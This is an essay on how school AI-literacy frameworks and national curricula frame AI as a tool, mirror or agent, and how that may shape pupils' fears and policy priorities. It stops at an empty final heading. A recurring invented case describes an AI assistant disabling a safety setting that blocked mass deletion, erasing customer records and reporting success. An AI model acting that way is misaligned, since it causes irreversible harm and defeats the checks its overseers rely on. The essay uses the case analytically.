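# What schools teach people AI is, and how that affects the risks they worry about

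## What is a mental model of AI, and how could a lesson change what someone fears?

School systems are adding artificial intelligence to what they teach, usually under the name "AI literacy", which means the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for primary and secondary schools, the AILit Framework. Its definition of AI literacy, in the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, also includes attitudes, so the framework is meant to shape how pupils feel about the technology as well as teach them facts about it.

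A lesson also gives pupils a picture of what AI is, even if the teacher doesn't intend it to. A teacher can compare a chatbot to a calculator, explain that it repeats the prejudices in the text it learned from, or describe it as a system that works towards a goal and chooses its own steps. Pupils who accept different descriptions could reasonably expect different things to go wrong, and could grow up wanting different protections from government. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because the claim combines what a pupil hears, what she then believes and what she comes to fear.

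### Descriptions, beliefs and attitudes

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a thing is and how it behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. A wrong model can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and may therefore unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

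In *Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1983) distinguished four things when writing about machines much simpler than AI. The target system, *t*, is the device itself. The conceptual model, C(*t*), is an account of the device that teachers, designers and scientists devise to help explain it. The mental model, M(*t*), is the user's actual understanding of the device. A researcher can only build a model of that understanding, C(M(*t*)). In a classroom, *t* might be a chatbot, C(*t*) the textbook's account of it, M(*t*) the pupil's understanding of it, and C(M(*t*)) the score a researcher calculates from the pupil's questionnaire.

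Norman thought a user's mental model of a system, M(*t*), should follow simply from the conceptual model used to teach it, C(*t*), but found that it often does not. He watched experienced users of pocket calculators press the clear button several times, even on calculators that didn't need it. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she was afraid of accidentally wiping the memory. He observed that people keep such habits even when they know they are unnecessary, because the habits take little effort and save thought. A pupil may likewise recite the textbook's definition of a chatbot and still worry about hurting its feelings.

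Finding out what a pupil believes is also hard. Researchers use interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and free drawing. Sanchez and colleagues warn that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare. A child who draws a robot when asked to draw AI may believe that AI has a body, or may just find a robot easier to draw than a data centre.

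The pupil hears a frame, a way of describing something that emphasises some features and leaves others out. Entman (1993) argues in *Framing* that a communicator who frames an event may define the problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. He adds that the frame in a text may differ from the one that guides the reader's thinking, since readers bring their own stored ideas.

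Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by deaths (400 people die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody does), only 22 percent chose it. So a frame can change a person's choice without changing what the person believes, by changing which consideration they have in mind. This makes the effects of AI lessons harder to study, because a pupil who asks for stricter rules an hour after class may have learned something about AI or may only have one danger fresh in her memory.

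Fear is a kind of attitude. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) separate what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. None of these translates directly into the others. The vast majority of the AI survey questions they examined measure what people think.

Risk perception is how likely and how serious a person judges a harm to be. Researchers have studied it for decades. *Perception of risk (1987)* states the assumption behind this work, that regulators need to know how people think about hazards or their well-meant policies may fail. Policy priority is the harm or safeguard a person wants government or companies to deal with first. It can easily differ from the harm they judge most serious. Someone can think that a machine takeover would be the worst thing imaginable but unlikely, and want online fraud dealt with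 first.

### Tool, mirror and agent

In the tool frame, AI is an instrument whose effects depend on the people who build and use it. In the mirror frame, AI reflects its training data and the human choices and biases in that data. In the agent frame, AI is a system that pursues goals and acts with some independence, whether or not it resembles a person.

These are a few of the many analogies people use for AI. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the research organisation Institute for Law and AI, counts 55 and sorts them into five themes, noting what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention.

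| Theme | Some of the metaphors | What one of them emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | software, brain, black box, alien | Black box: opacity, loss of human control |
| How it works | agent, optimisation process, stochastic parrot | Agent: goals and incentives, harmful interactions between systems, power moving away from people |
| How people relate to it | tool, animal, slave, mirror to humanity | Tool: reliability and engineering |
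| What people use it for | companion, judge, weapon, the new electricity | Judge: due process, bias |
| What side effects it has | pollutant, usurper of human decisions | Pollutant: energy costs, supply chains |

Calling AI a tool or a mirror describes how people relate to it, while calling it an agent describes how it works, so the three frames are compatible. One system can serve a user's purposes, reproduce the biases in its data and choose its own steps towards a goal. A teacher who uses only one frame is choosing which of these to emphasise.

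How much the emphasis matters is uncertain. The review cites a 2011 experiment in which readers who saw crime described as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who saw it described as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. A smaller majority of the second group still favoured law and order. LawAI also holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. This is slightly at odds with its own warning that analogies can credit a technology with traits it does not have.

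### Dennett's three stances

Much of the theory behind such distinctions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, that a person might use to predict a chess computer's next move.

- From the physical stance, one takes the actual state of the circuits and works forward by the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but the labour would be absurd, and people mostly save the physical stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in").
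- From the design stance, one learns how the program works and assumes that every part does its job. Predictions fail if something malfunctions.
- From the intentional stance, one ignores the mechanism, credits the computer with information and with goals such as checkmate, and asks what the most rational move would be. Predictions fail if the computer malfunctions, and also if its design falls short of the best play.

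Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of beating one was to take the intentional stance. He regarded the choice of stance as purely practical. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

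A frame, which is a speaker's way of describing something, encourages a stance, which is an observer's way of predicting it. Pupils who hear that AI is a tool will tend to ask what it is for and whether it is working properly, which is the design stance. The agent frame encourages the intentional stance. The mirror frame fits less neatly because it explains a system's behaviour by where that behaviour came from. Perhaps it encourages a version of the design stance for systems whose design nobody wrote out in full. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, based videos on the three stances, but their intentional version presents AI as a companion, which adds friendship to agency.

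The chess example makes the intentional stance look easier to apply than it often is, because everyone knows that a chess program aims at checkmate. Dennett conceded that prediction becomes precarious when the observer cannot tell what goals and information a system has, and people using a general-purpose AI assistant often cannot tell. A pupil who learns the agent frame learns to ask what the system is trying to do, but may have no good way to answer.

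### Goals without feelings

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings, understanding or intentions to something that is not human. The agent frame is not a case of it, though people often treat it as one. The chess program pursues checkmate, and defends its queen along the way, without minding whether it loses. Dennett said that treating the program as an intentional system has nothing to do with whether it is conscious. He called applying the same stance to imagined creatures on another planet "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because the observer attributes only rationality, perception and action to them, not human hopes and pleasures.

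Psychologists draw a similar line. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review work that divides perceived minds into agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, hunger, pleasure), and point out that crediting a system with agency does not imply experience. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. The term combines two of the frames, which is probably an advantage.

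In everyday speech, people talk about machines as if they had minds, saying for example that a watch does not realise the clocks have changed. *Talking About Large Language Models (2022)* defends such talk as harmless shorthand because nobody seriously asks the watch to get it right next time. But people do ask that of chatbots. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent conversation suggests a mind so strongly that the impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer, and that even the grammar of "ChatGPT says" presents the program as a speaker. A lesson on AI agents may therefore leave some pupils believing that AI has feelings, whatever the teacher intended.

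The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a post introducing the final AILit Framework, Rowe (2026) writes that the framework's competences reinforce that AI systems are not human. This addresses anthropomorphism but leaves open whether the systems pursue goals.

### One accident, three descriptions

In an invented case, a furniture company has an AI assistant that can read and change its customer database. An employee tells it to remove duplicate and inactive entries. A safety setting blocks the first mass deletion. The assistant switches the setting off, deletes 4,000 records and reports that the job is done. Several hundred of the records belonged to customers with open orders. Many of these customers had entries that looked like duplicates because staff had spelt their names in different ways over the years.

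Someone who thinks of the assistant as a tool focuses on the operator, who gave a vague instruction to a powerful program without making a copy first. To that person, the obvious remedy is to teach users how to word a request, what to check, and when to keep a backup.

Someone using the mirror frame would ask where the behaviour came from. Staff had entered unfamiliar names carelessly for years, and the assistant's training text may well have contained many clean-up scripts in which a programmer turns off a warning and carries on. This person would blame the data and the designers who chose it, and would want the company to audit both.

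Someone with the agent frame in mind would focus on the safety setting, because the system had a goal, met an obstacle and removed it. Clearer instructions and cleaner records might have prevented this accident but left the same tendency in place for the next one. This person would therefore want the company to deny the system access to safety settings, require a person's approval for mass deletions, and have a reliable way to stop the system halfway. To them, loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions, looks like a larger version of something that has already happened. The same worry makes little sense to someone who thinks of AI only as a tool, because tools don't work around obstacles.

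Each frame can help people avoid responsibility. A common objection to the agent frame is that it lets a company say the AI did it, and this objection has some force. Similarly, LawAI notes that the mirror metaphor may imply that bias comes from society and not from the technology, which would help designers avoid blame. The tool frame can also help a vendor avoid blame for shipping an assistant able to disable its own safeguards. Saying that the system caused harm by pursuing its goal does not make it morally responsible, because somebody gave it its permissions. A careful company would train its staff, audit its data and restrict the assistant. The frames matter most when a company has the money or attention for only one of these.

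### The four links from curriculum to policy

For lessons about AI to change public priorities, four things have to happen. A curriculum has to change what teachers say, and that has to change what pupils believe. Those beliefs have to change which harms seem likely and serious, and those judgements have to change what people want government or companies to deal with first. Some of the effect is probably lost at each step. If, for illustration, half of it survived each step, one sixteenth would remain at the end.

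The text of a curriculum is evidence of what its writers wanted. Showing that it affected teachers requires observing lessons, ideally in schools that have adopted it and in similar schools that have not yet, because teachers also get ideas about AI from the news and from using AI products.

Researchers can test how teaching changes pupils' mental models by assigning classes at random to lessons that differ only in how they frame AI. They would test pupils' beliefs before the lesson, straight after it and some months later, since Norman found that people forget the details of systems they have not used for a while. The tests should ask for predictions, such as whether the furniture company's assistant would stop at a locked setting, because a pupil can repeat the word "tool" without holding the mental model.

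Correlations mislead most easily at the step from belief to perceived risk. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT (2025)* describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on people who received nonsensical answers from the chatbot. Those with a computing background or long experience took the nonsense for an error and carried on. Novices took it for an autonomous act and came away with a general fear of AI. We would expect this if mental models govern fear. But the study did not randomly assign expertise, so novices may have differed from experts in other ways, and anxiety may have led some people to see the chatbot as an agent. An experiment would give better evidence if it changed the beliefs of randomly chosen participants, confirmed the change, and found that their perceived risk changed too.

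To learn how perceived risk affects policy priorities, a study has to make people rank safeguards or trade one against another, because a person who rates every harm as serious can approve every safeguard on a list. Trust also matters. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in the surveys they reviewed often have only low to moderate confidence in technology companies or governments to manage AI. Someone who fears a harm but expects nothing from either may not ask them to act on it.

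No study could yet have followed pupils through all four links under the new framework, because schools have had its final version only since June 2026 and a child who starts secondary school under it will not vote for years.

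## What do the international frameworks say AI is?

People who write curricula and textbooks borrow from existing documents, and the AILit Framework has been an obvious source since June 2026. It is not binding, and the OECD and the European Commission expect and encourage schools to adapt it. Its wording can still reach pupils whose teachers have never read it, because textbook writers may copy it and because it contributes to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which will cover AI literacy in 2029.

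Most of the AILit Framework consists of 19 competences, meaning things a pupil should be able to do. Seven are in the domain Engage with AI, and the domains Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI have four each. Every competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, each with a classroom scenario. The framework sets out what pupils should believe about AI mostly in 17 numbered knowledge statements, and each competence refers to at least one of them.

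*Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the official German edition of the OECD and European Union's framework, gives a formal definition of AI near the front, taken from the EU's AI Act. The definition describes AI as a machine-based system that operates with varying degrees of autonomy, may adapt after people start using it, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that serve explicit or implicit objectives. Autonomy and objectives belong to the agent frame, so someone who read only this definition would expect a curriculum about agents and would be surprised by the rest.

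### "A nonhuman tool"

The competence Engage with AI 2 presents AI most plainly as a tool. At the basic level, pupils learn that AI is "a nonhuman tool" that produces outputs from patterns in data and lacks authentic context or understanding. Their teacher introduces common phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", and the pupils pick out the misleading ones, explain what is wrong with them and write better descriptions. At the intermediate level, they choose a myth that their classmates believe, such as that AI is always correct, and make a poster, video or podcast against it. Advanced pupils compare the design choices that make AI products seem friendly or intelligent, and practise explaining the products without mentioning human qualities.

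The competence is also based on the idea that wording affects how people understand AI, since advanced pupils should describe AI "knowing that their phrasing shapes understanding". If that is right, the same applies to the framework's own wording, and the word "tool" should be examined as closely as pupils examine "thinks".

Hardly anyone would object to calling AI "nonhuman", which only denies anthropomorphism. "Tool" is a stronger claim, so a pupil could agree that AI is nonhuman but doubt that it is a tool. The exercise doesn't separate the two claims. Its sample phrases are easy cases, and it offers no rule for harder ones such as "the chess program is trying to protect its queen", a description that predicts the next move rather well. A pupil who has learned to cross out "thinks" will probably cross out "is trying to" as well.

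The OECD and European Union make a finer distinction in a passage for adults, a box about young people who mistake AI for a person. It says that AI systems generate results that are statistically likely to reach a goal or earn a reward, and do so without consciousness, understanding or intention. This is close to the thin kind of goal-seeking that Dennett attributed to chess computers. The basic level of Engage with AI 2 includes the point about what AI lacks but omits the one about goals and rewards.

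The advanced exercise contains a smaller mistake. Pupils should explain outputs in terms of "programmed processes rather than human qualities", but in Manage AI 2 they learn that some systems follow rules people programmed while others learn patterns from data. Chatbots learn most of their behaviour from data, so "programmed" is the wrong word for it.

Elsewhere the framework tends to assume that AI is a tool. In Manage AI 1, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to one of four corners to show whether they would leave the task to AI, to people or to both, or cannot decide. The exercise doesn't cover what the system might do with the task. The Create with AI domain is different, because its subtitle invites pupils to use AI "as a creative partner". In the OECD's introduction to that domain, Victor Lee of Stanford University, a member of the project's expert group, talks of using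 a language model as a thought partner he can improvise with. Pupils who did Engage with AI 2 and then a Create with AI activity might reasonably wonder whether AI is a tool or a partner.

### Human choices in the machine

One of the four groups of knowledge statements, "AI reflects human choices and perspectives", belongs entirely to the mirror frame. According to statement 2.1, people design the algorithms, collect and label the data and moderate harmful content, so AI systems reflect those people's choices, assumptions and labour practices. According to statement 2.5, bias is inherent in AI systems, and people can increase or reduce it "accidentally or deliberately" at any stage from design to use.

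LawAI worried that the mirror metaphor might lead people to blame society for bias and excuse the designers. The framework mostly avoids this because it also covers the designers' role. In Engage with AI 6, beginners list data about a person, such as height or favourite colour, then use what they know about each other to work out what the data leave out. Intermediate pupils ask why facial recognition performs differently across demographic groups. Advanced pupils study how companies and institutions build AI systems to serve particular interests.

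The best of these exercises needs no computer. In Shape AI 3, pupils vote on a class pet, draw a bar chart, and compare the result with their own preferences and with surveys of the whole year group and the whole school. They see the winner change with the data, then consider how an AI system's recommendation would change too. I expect a pupil would remember this longer than a definition of bias.

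The frame goes too far in the introduction to Shape AI, where the OECD wants pupils to see AI systems as "deliberate and human-driven, rather than inevitable". "Rather than inevitable" is fair, since people do decide whether to build these systems. But nobody deliberately chose much of what a trained system does. Knowledge statement 3.4 acknowledges that it can be difficult or even impossible to explain how an algorithm reaches its results, which suggests that people did not intend all of them.

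### Where the agent appears

The agent frame appears only in fragments, many of them in places pupils are unlikely to see. Statement 1.2 describes machines as learning "with varying levels of autonomy, adaptiveness and accuracy". Statement 2.4 mentions reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by feedback and rewards. The glossary defines AI agents as advanced systems that reason autonomously, and plan and carry out complex tasks, on the basis of high-level goals. The word "reason" conflicts with what Engage with AI 2 teaches pupils. None of the 19 competences or their classroom scenarios mentions AI agents by name. The introduction describes two kinds of AI, generative and predictive.

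Manage AI comes closest in substance to treating AI as an agent. Pupils decide which parts of a task to delegate to AI and check the results. In Manage AI 4, intermediate pupils watch short videos of self-driving cars, compare the cars' decisions with those a human driver might make, and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. A car that perceives a junction and decides to cross it is an agent, whether or not the class uses that word.

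The pupils discuss when a person ought to take over, but not whether the person would be able to. Self-driving cars make this question easy to overlook, because a car does not bypass its own brake. The furniture company's assistant, which switched off the setting that blocked it, is a harder case. Advanced pupils studying the same competence learn to set checkpoints in a project and to change the roles of people and AI when the work goes off target. This is sensible advice, but it works only if the system stops at the checkpoints.

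### Which dangers pupils hear about

The competences name a fair number of risks. The table's last column is an interpretation of where each exercise leads pupils to look for the cause.

| Risk | Competence | What pupils do | Likely cause, as pupils would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Engage with AI 6 | Ask why facial recognition works differently across groups | Data and design choices |
| Loss of privacy | Engage with AI 7 | Weigh personalised discounts against the use of their browsing history | Companies that collect data |
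| False content | Engage with AI 3 | Check AI-generated restaurant tips against other sources | System errors that users fail to catch |
| Persuasion | Engage with AI 1 | Look for "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies in screenshots of chatbots | Products built to hold attention |
| Narrowed views | Engage with AI 4 | Discuss how recommendations on social media might affect voting | Recommendation systems and the data they use |
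| Copyright | Create with AI 4 | Discuss AI-generated music that imitates a famous artist | Training data and users |
| Energy use | Engage with AI 5 | Compare the training of a large model with household energy use | Hardware and business decisions |

The rest of the document adds risks from pupils' own use of AI. The OECD and European Union cite a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers had used AI companions, programs designed for personal conversation, and they warn of emotional attachment and harmful advice. They also warn that pupils who let AI do their thinking may get worse at thinking for themselves.

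Loss of control does not appear in the competences, the knowledge statements, the glossary or the background chapters. The closest statement is 4.1, which says people must "exercise agency and preserve the capacity to make intentional and autonomous decisions". This is about people letting AI decide too much for them, which is a different problem from people being unable to correct an AI system. The glossary defines artificial general intelligence as systems that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and competence of a well-educated adult, and says that no such systems exist at present.

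There are decent reasons to leave out loss of control, since the framework covers primary schools and was meant to fit into ordinary lessons. But the omission also follows from the frames. Every risk in the table has a human cause and a human remedy: someone checks the answer, changes the data, redesigns the product or regulates the company. A pupil could reach the advanced level in all 19 competences without coming across an example of an AI system working around a restriction.

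### What the consultation changed

The OECD's May 2025 draft had 22 competences and five groups of knowledge statements. It was in some respects closer to the agent frame, since its explanation of the nature of AI listed "autonomous agents" beside classifiers and generative AI, and mentioned systems that execute sequences of actions.

CodeAI, an American non-profit that was called Code.org when the draft came out, was responsible for project management, research, drafting and handling feedback. The European Commission co-funded the work, and an international group of experts advised. Code.org became known for its school programming lessons, which may help explain why the framework usually explains what AI is by describing how a machine processes data.

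More than 2,000 people in over 100 countries commented on the draft. Teachers and other educators gave 41 percent of the answers to the online survey. Representatives of young people, whose understanding of AI is at stake, gave only 3 percent, and parents or carers gave 1 percent.

According to the published summary of the feedback, respondents wanted more self-reflection, especially about companion apps and chatbots, and more chances for pupils to make decisions about AI. They found the draft too positive about AI's role in pupils' lives and asked for healthy scepticism. They also wanted more on AI's environmental impact, and levels of progression that teachers could use. The OECD credits the consultation with the three levels, the greater weight on well-being, and the idea that declining to use AI can be a responsible choice.

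Some small edits put more emphasis on the difference between AI and humans. The draft's first knowledge statement began with algorithms, while the final one begins with "AI is not human". The final text also describes generative AI as producing "advanced outputs" instead of "human-like outputs". The lesson on anthropomorphism was originally in the creative domain, where pupils compared human art with AI art. It moved to the foundational domain, which all pupils should master first, where the words "nonhuman tool" were added.

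Meanwhile, the material on agents shrank. The draft's explanation that named autonomous agents is gone, as is its group of statements on work, which included the principle that humans must be responsible for decisions that reflect human judgement and ethical considerations. Delegating tasks to AI is now part of Manage AI 3 instead of a separate competence. But Manage AI 4, on monitoring AI throughout a task, has no counterpart among the draft's competences for managing AI.

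None of the five themes in the feedback concerns AI agents, so the people consulted probably did not ask for these cuts. The cuts look more like a side effect of removing human traits from the description of AI, since a writer doing that can easily remove goals and actions too. The OECD and European Union explain that new research on young people's use of AI for emotional support led them to state explicitly that AI is not human and that nobody should treat it as human. That is a good reason to discourage children from befriending chatbots, but not to stop describing AI as something that acts.

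### UNESCO's framework for students

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its AI competency framework for students in 2024, before the OECD's draft. The framework groups twelve competences under four headings: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Judging by the headings, it starts from people and what they want from the technology, which fits the tool and mirror frames better than the agent frame.

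The AILit Framework takes part of its definition of AI literacy from UNESCO and credits UNESCO with influencing its concern with global relevance and implementation. UNESCO's work also prompted the framework's separation of what pupils should learn from what teachers should do to help. The framework cites UNESCO again when it says pupils should ask whom AI systems benefit or harm and how the systems affect personal autonomy.

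The technical parts, including the nature of AI and the role of data in training, draw on the "5 Big Ideas in AI" from AI4K12, an American project on AI in schools. The agreement between the international frameworks is therefore easier to see in their values than in how they explain what the technology does.

### A test in 2029

PISA will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The OECD published the first draft of the test's own framework, *Navigating an Evolving World*, in 2026. The OECD and European Union say the test will measure how well pupils can critically navigate a digital media landscape that AI increasingly influences. They describe the test as broader than the AILit Framework, which deals with AI specifically.

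The draft's "big ideas" treat AI as media made by people with interests. This resembles the mirror frame but emphasizes motives instead of data. Pupils who learn it will ask who made something and what the maker wants from them. Those are excellent questions to ask about a chatbot that flatters its users or a video generated to sway an election. They are less useful for the furniture company's assistant, because nobody at the company or the vendor wanted it to disable the safety setting.

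Schools may adapt the AILit Framework to their circumstances, and governments can write national curricula that differ from it, but a test that compares countries needs comparable questions and marking everywhere. Suppose PISA asked pupils why the assistant deleted the records. One pupil answers that the employee gave a vague instruction, another that the training data contained bad habits, and a third that the system was pursuing its task and removed an obstacle. All three have a point. If the marking scheme accepted only the first two answers, the score would measure agreement with a frame as well as knowledge of AI, and countries that wanted a better score would have a reason to teach that frame.

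The test could also be useful to researchers, since it would give comparable figures on how well 15-year-olds in many countries answer questions about AI. But Norman's caution applies here too, because a pupil can avoid writing "AI thinks" in the exam and still believe it. One round of testing also cannot show whether lessons changed pupils' minds, because there is no earlier round to compare it with.

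### Testing before agreeing

Critics object that PISA will test AI literacy before anyone has agreed what it is. Both the draft and final versions of the OECD's own AILit Framework list disagreement about what AI literacy means and how schools should teach it as the first obstacle. The final version draws on at least half a dozen earlier frameworks, each with its own idea of the subject. Its definition is based partly on the AI Act, whose Article 4 asks companies and other organisations to make sure their staff understand AI well enough, which is a narrower aim than a school has for a ten-year-old.

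The order of events also gives the critics some support. PISA's governing board approved the AILit Framework for the OECD on 8 April 2026, when the test's separate framework already had a first draft. The OECD, which will measure AI literacy, has thus taken a leading part in defining it. Many people who commented on the AILit draft had already started adapting it for their own use before it was approved.

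The OECD's main reason for acting now is urgency. It cites a 2025 survey by Google and Livity in which 88 percent of Europeans aged 13 to 15, and 96 percent of those aged 16 to 18, used AI tools at least a few times a week for learning and creative tasks. In a Eurobarometer survey, 63 percent of respondents agreed that everyone would need to be AI-literate by 2030. Research struggles to keep pace with new products, so settled evidence may take a long time to arrive. The OECD presents the AILit Framework as a starting point for a common language, which the critics say is missing. It also hopes that the concepts it chose will outlast particular products, and respondents to the consultation thought they would. The test should produce data that countries can compare.

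These are good arguments for teaching children about AI this year, but weaker ones for comparing countries in 2029. A country can start teaching with a provisional definition and revise it later, but a score is hard to reinterpret once newspapers have printed the league table. The OECD might partly address this by publishing marks for questions about what kind of thing AI is separately from marks for checking facts or spotting a biased dataset, where most experts would agree on the right answer.

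## How do national school curricula describe AI?

Most pupils will encounter the international frameworks, if at all, through their own governments' documents, which vary widely. China's authorities have published a new document on AI in schools every year since 2024. England's computing curriculum predates ChatGPT by nine years and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

### Four questions to ask of a sentence

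Curriculum writers rarely state how they frame AI, so readers have to infer it from the wording. Useful clues are the grammatical subject of each sentence, the verbs used with AI, the harms the writers name, and who they say should prevent them.

One sentence in the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026, translated by Georgetown University) concerns mechanisms to prevent "the use of AI to commit forgery and fraud", academic misconduct, exhausting competition over exams, and leaks of private information.

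- Subject: the mechanisms, which include assessment, monitoring and emergency response.
- Verbs that AI takes: none, because AI is the thing people use.
- Harms: fraud, misconduct, excessive competition and loss of privacy.
- Who should prevent them: nobody in this sentence, though the plan later divides the work among education departments and other ministries.

The ministry's sentence belongs to the tool frame, since someone commits the fraud and AI is the instrument. A sentence about preventing AI from committing fraud would use nearly the same words but belong to the agent frame.

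Grammar is only modest evidence of what a writer means. Chinese officials often leave out the subject of a sentence, and the translator then has to supply a phrase such as "shall be improved", so a sentence that names no one responsible may reflect the language and not the policy. Someone who writes "the algorithm decides" may be thinking of something no more independent than a spreadsheet.

### Lessons about AI and rules for using it

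In May 2025 China's education ministry released a general education guide on what pupils should learn about AI and a separate guide on how schools may use generative AI products. According to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025), the second guide bars primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own and teachers from letting AI replace their main teaching role. Following these rules does not require pupils to learn what AI is.

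Much of what other governments publish about AI in schools is also about use. England's Department for Education has issued guidance on generative AI for schools and colleges, and safety expectations for the products they buy. Estonia's national AI Leap programme began in September 2025 by giving about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 access to AI applications and training their teachers. Its national curriculum, a government regulation, covers digital competence in general and expects pupils to judge whether information is reliable and to protect their privacy and digital identity.

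Of China's documents, the curriculum standards carry the most weight. The Chinese Ministry of Education describes the curriculum as an expression of the will of the state in the forewords to both *普通高中信息技术课程标准(2017年版)* (2018), the information technology standard for senior high schools, and *义务教育信息科技课程标准(2022年版)* (2022), its counterpart for the nine years of compulsory schooling. The ministry has since added to the standards with notices such as *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), which set the goal of making AI education basically universal by 2030. The youngest pupils should experience AI, older primary and junior high pupils should understand and apply it, and senior high pupils should create projects with it.

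The 2026 plan leaves content and class hours largely to local authorities. Beijing requires at least eight class hours a year, little more than one school day, according to the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025). Guangdong province recommends six to ten a year up to grade 9, then one every two weeks in grades 10 and 11. Wu's *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (2025) reports that Hangzhou requires at least ten a year and that Beijing's courses cover 1.83 million pupils.

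Jixi Education Bureau's *教AI案例征集指南* (2026), a call for sample AI lessons from teachers in a north-eastern Chinese city, includes a detailed list of suggested lesson content. Teachers don't have to follow the list. The call refers them to templates from a centre of the national ministry, so the list probably reflects more than the city's own views.

*Analyzing the Alignment between AI Curriculum and AI Textbooks through Text Mining* describes the content of earlier AI courses in Korea and India. Korea's was a high-school elective, "Introduction to AI", from 2020. Korea has since revised its whole national curriculum, which now requires at least 34 hours of informatics in primary school and 68 in middle school. India's was an optional subject for classes 11 and 12 from the Central Board of Secondary Education, a national examination board. In October 2025 India's government announced that AI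 and computational thinking would be taught from class 3, at about age eight, starting in the 2026–27 school year.

American states set their own curricula, so President Trump's April 2025 executive order on AI education cannot determine what schools teach. It directs federal agencies, sets up a task force and a student competition, and steers grant money towards AI. Teachers can turn to voluntary documents for content, including the 2017 standards of the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) and the guidelines of AI4K12. The two organisations also collaborated on *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students*, by Twarek, Koressel and colleagues, with funding from the National Science Foundation.

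| System | Main documents | Status | Ages and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | IT standards of 2017 and 2022; general AI guide of May 2025; action plan of April 2026 | National standards, guidance, and a notice from five ministries | All school ages; localities set the hours |
| South Korea | National curriculum as revised in 2022; 2020 AI elective before it | National curriculum | At least 34 hours of informatics in primary school, 68 in middle school; AI elective in high school |
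| India | Examination board's AI syllabus, 2023–24 edition | Optional subject | Ages 16–18; half the marks for practical work |
| England | Computing programmes of study, 2013 | Statutory in schools that local authorities maintain | Ages 5–16; no set hours |
| United States | Executive order, April 2025; CSTA standards, 2017; AI4K12 guidelines | The order binds federal agencies; the rest is voluntary | Ages 5–18; no national hours |
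| Estonia | National curricula of 2011, with later amendments; AI Leap | Government regulation; national programme | All school ages; AI Leap began with grades 10 and 11 |

England's position is due to change, since the government plans for schools to start teaching a revised curriculum in September 2028.

### What the wording conveys

The next table applies the four questions to each curriculum's documents on AI, or to the nearest equivalent if it has none. The frames in the last column are interpretations.

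| System | How AI appears | Harms named | Who should act | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Brings "both massive value and potential threat"; also software that pupils build | Privacy loss, bias, opacity, job losses, dependence, misinformation | Lawmakers, industry, the public, the individual | Mostly tool |
| South Korea (2020) | "AI and agent" is a key concept | Data bias, unfairness | Society in general | Agent, then mirror |
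| India (2023–24) | Methods such as regression and classification | Bias | Pupils, through "ethical decision making" | Tool and mirror |
| England | No mention; pupils "use technology safely, respectfully and responsibly" | Worrying content and contact | Pupils, who report it | Tool by default |
| United States | Order: a system for "human-defined objectives"; AI4K12: "agents" that reason | Order: none in particular; AI4K12: bias, "negative" effects on society | Not specified | Tool in the order, partly agent in AI4K12 |
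| Estonia | Digital technology in general | Loss of privacy and digital identity | Pupils | Tool by default |

The American order takes its definition of AI from a federal statute, under which AI makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The EU definition reproduced in the AILit Framework also allows for "implicit" objectives, which may be ones nobody wrote down. A pupil taught the American version learns that people set the goals. That is true of the instruction the furniture company's employee typed, but it doesn't cover the assistant's decision to switch off the safety setting.

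England and Estonia frame AI as a tool partly by accident. A general computing or digital curriculum naturally describes what pupils do with technology, and anyone who later adds a lesson about AI inherits that wording.

Among Chinese-speaking school systems, the plainest description of AI as a tool comes from Hong Kong, which runs its schools separately from the mainland. In a 2026 reference document for primary teachers, the Hong Kong Education Bureau tells schools to help pupils understand that AI is only an auxiliary tool. Its stated aim is to keep pupils from relying on AI too much and outsourcing their thinking. Though the advice is meant to protect how pupils think, calling AI "only" a tool is also a claim about what the technology is.

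### Three meanings of "agent"

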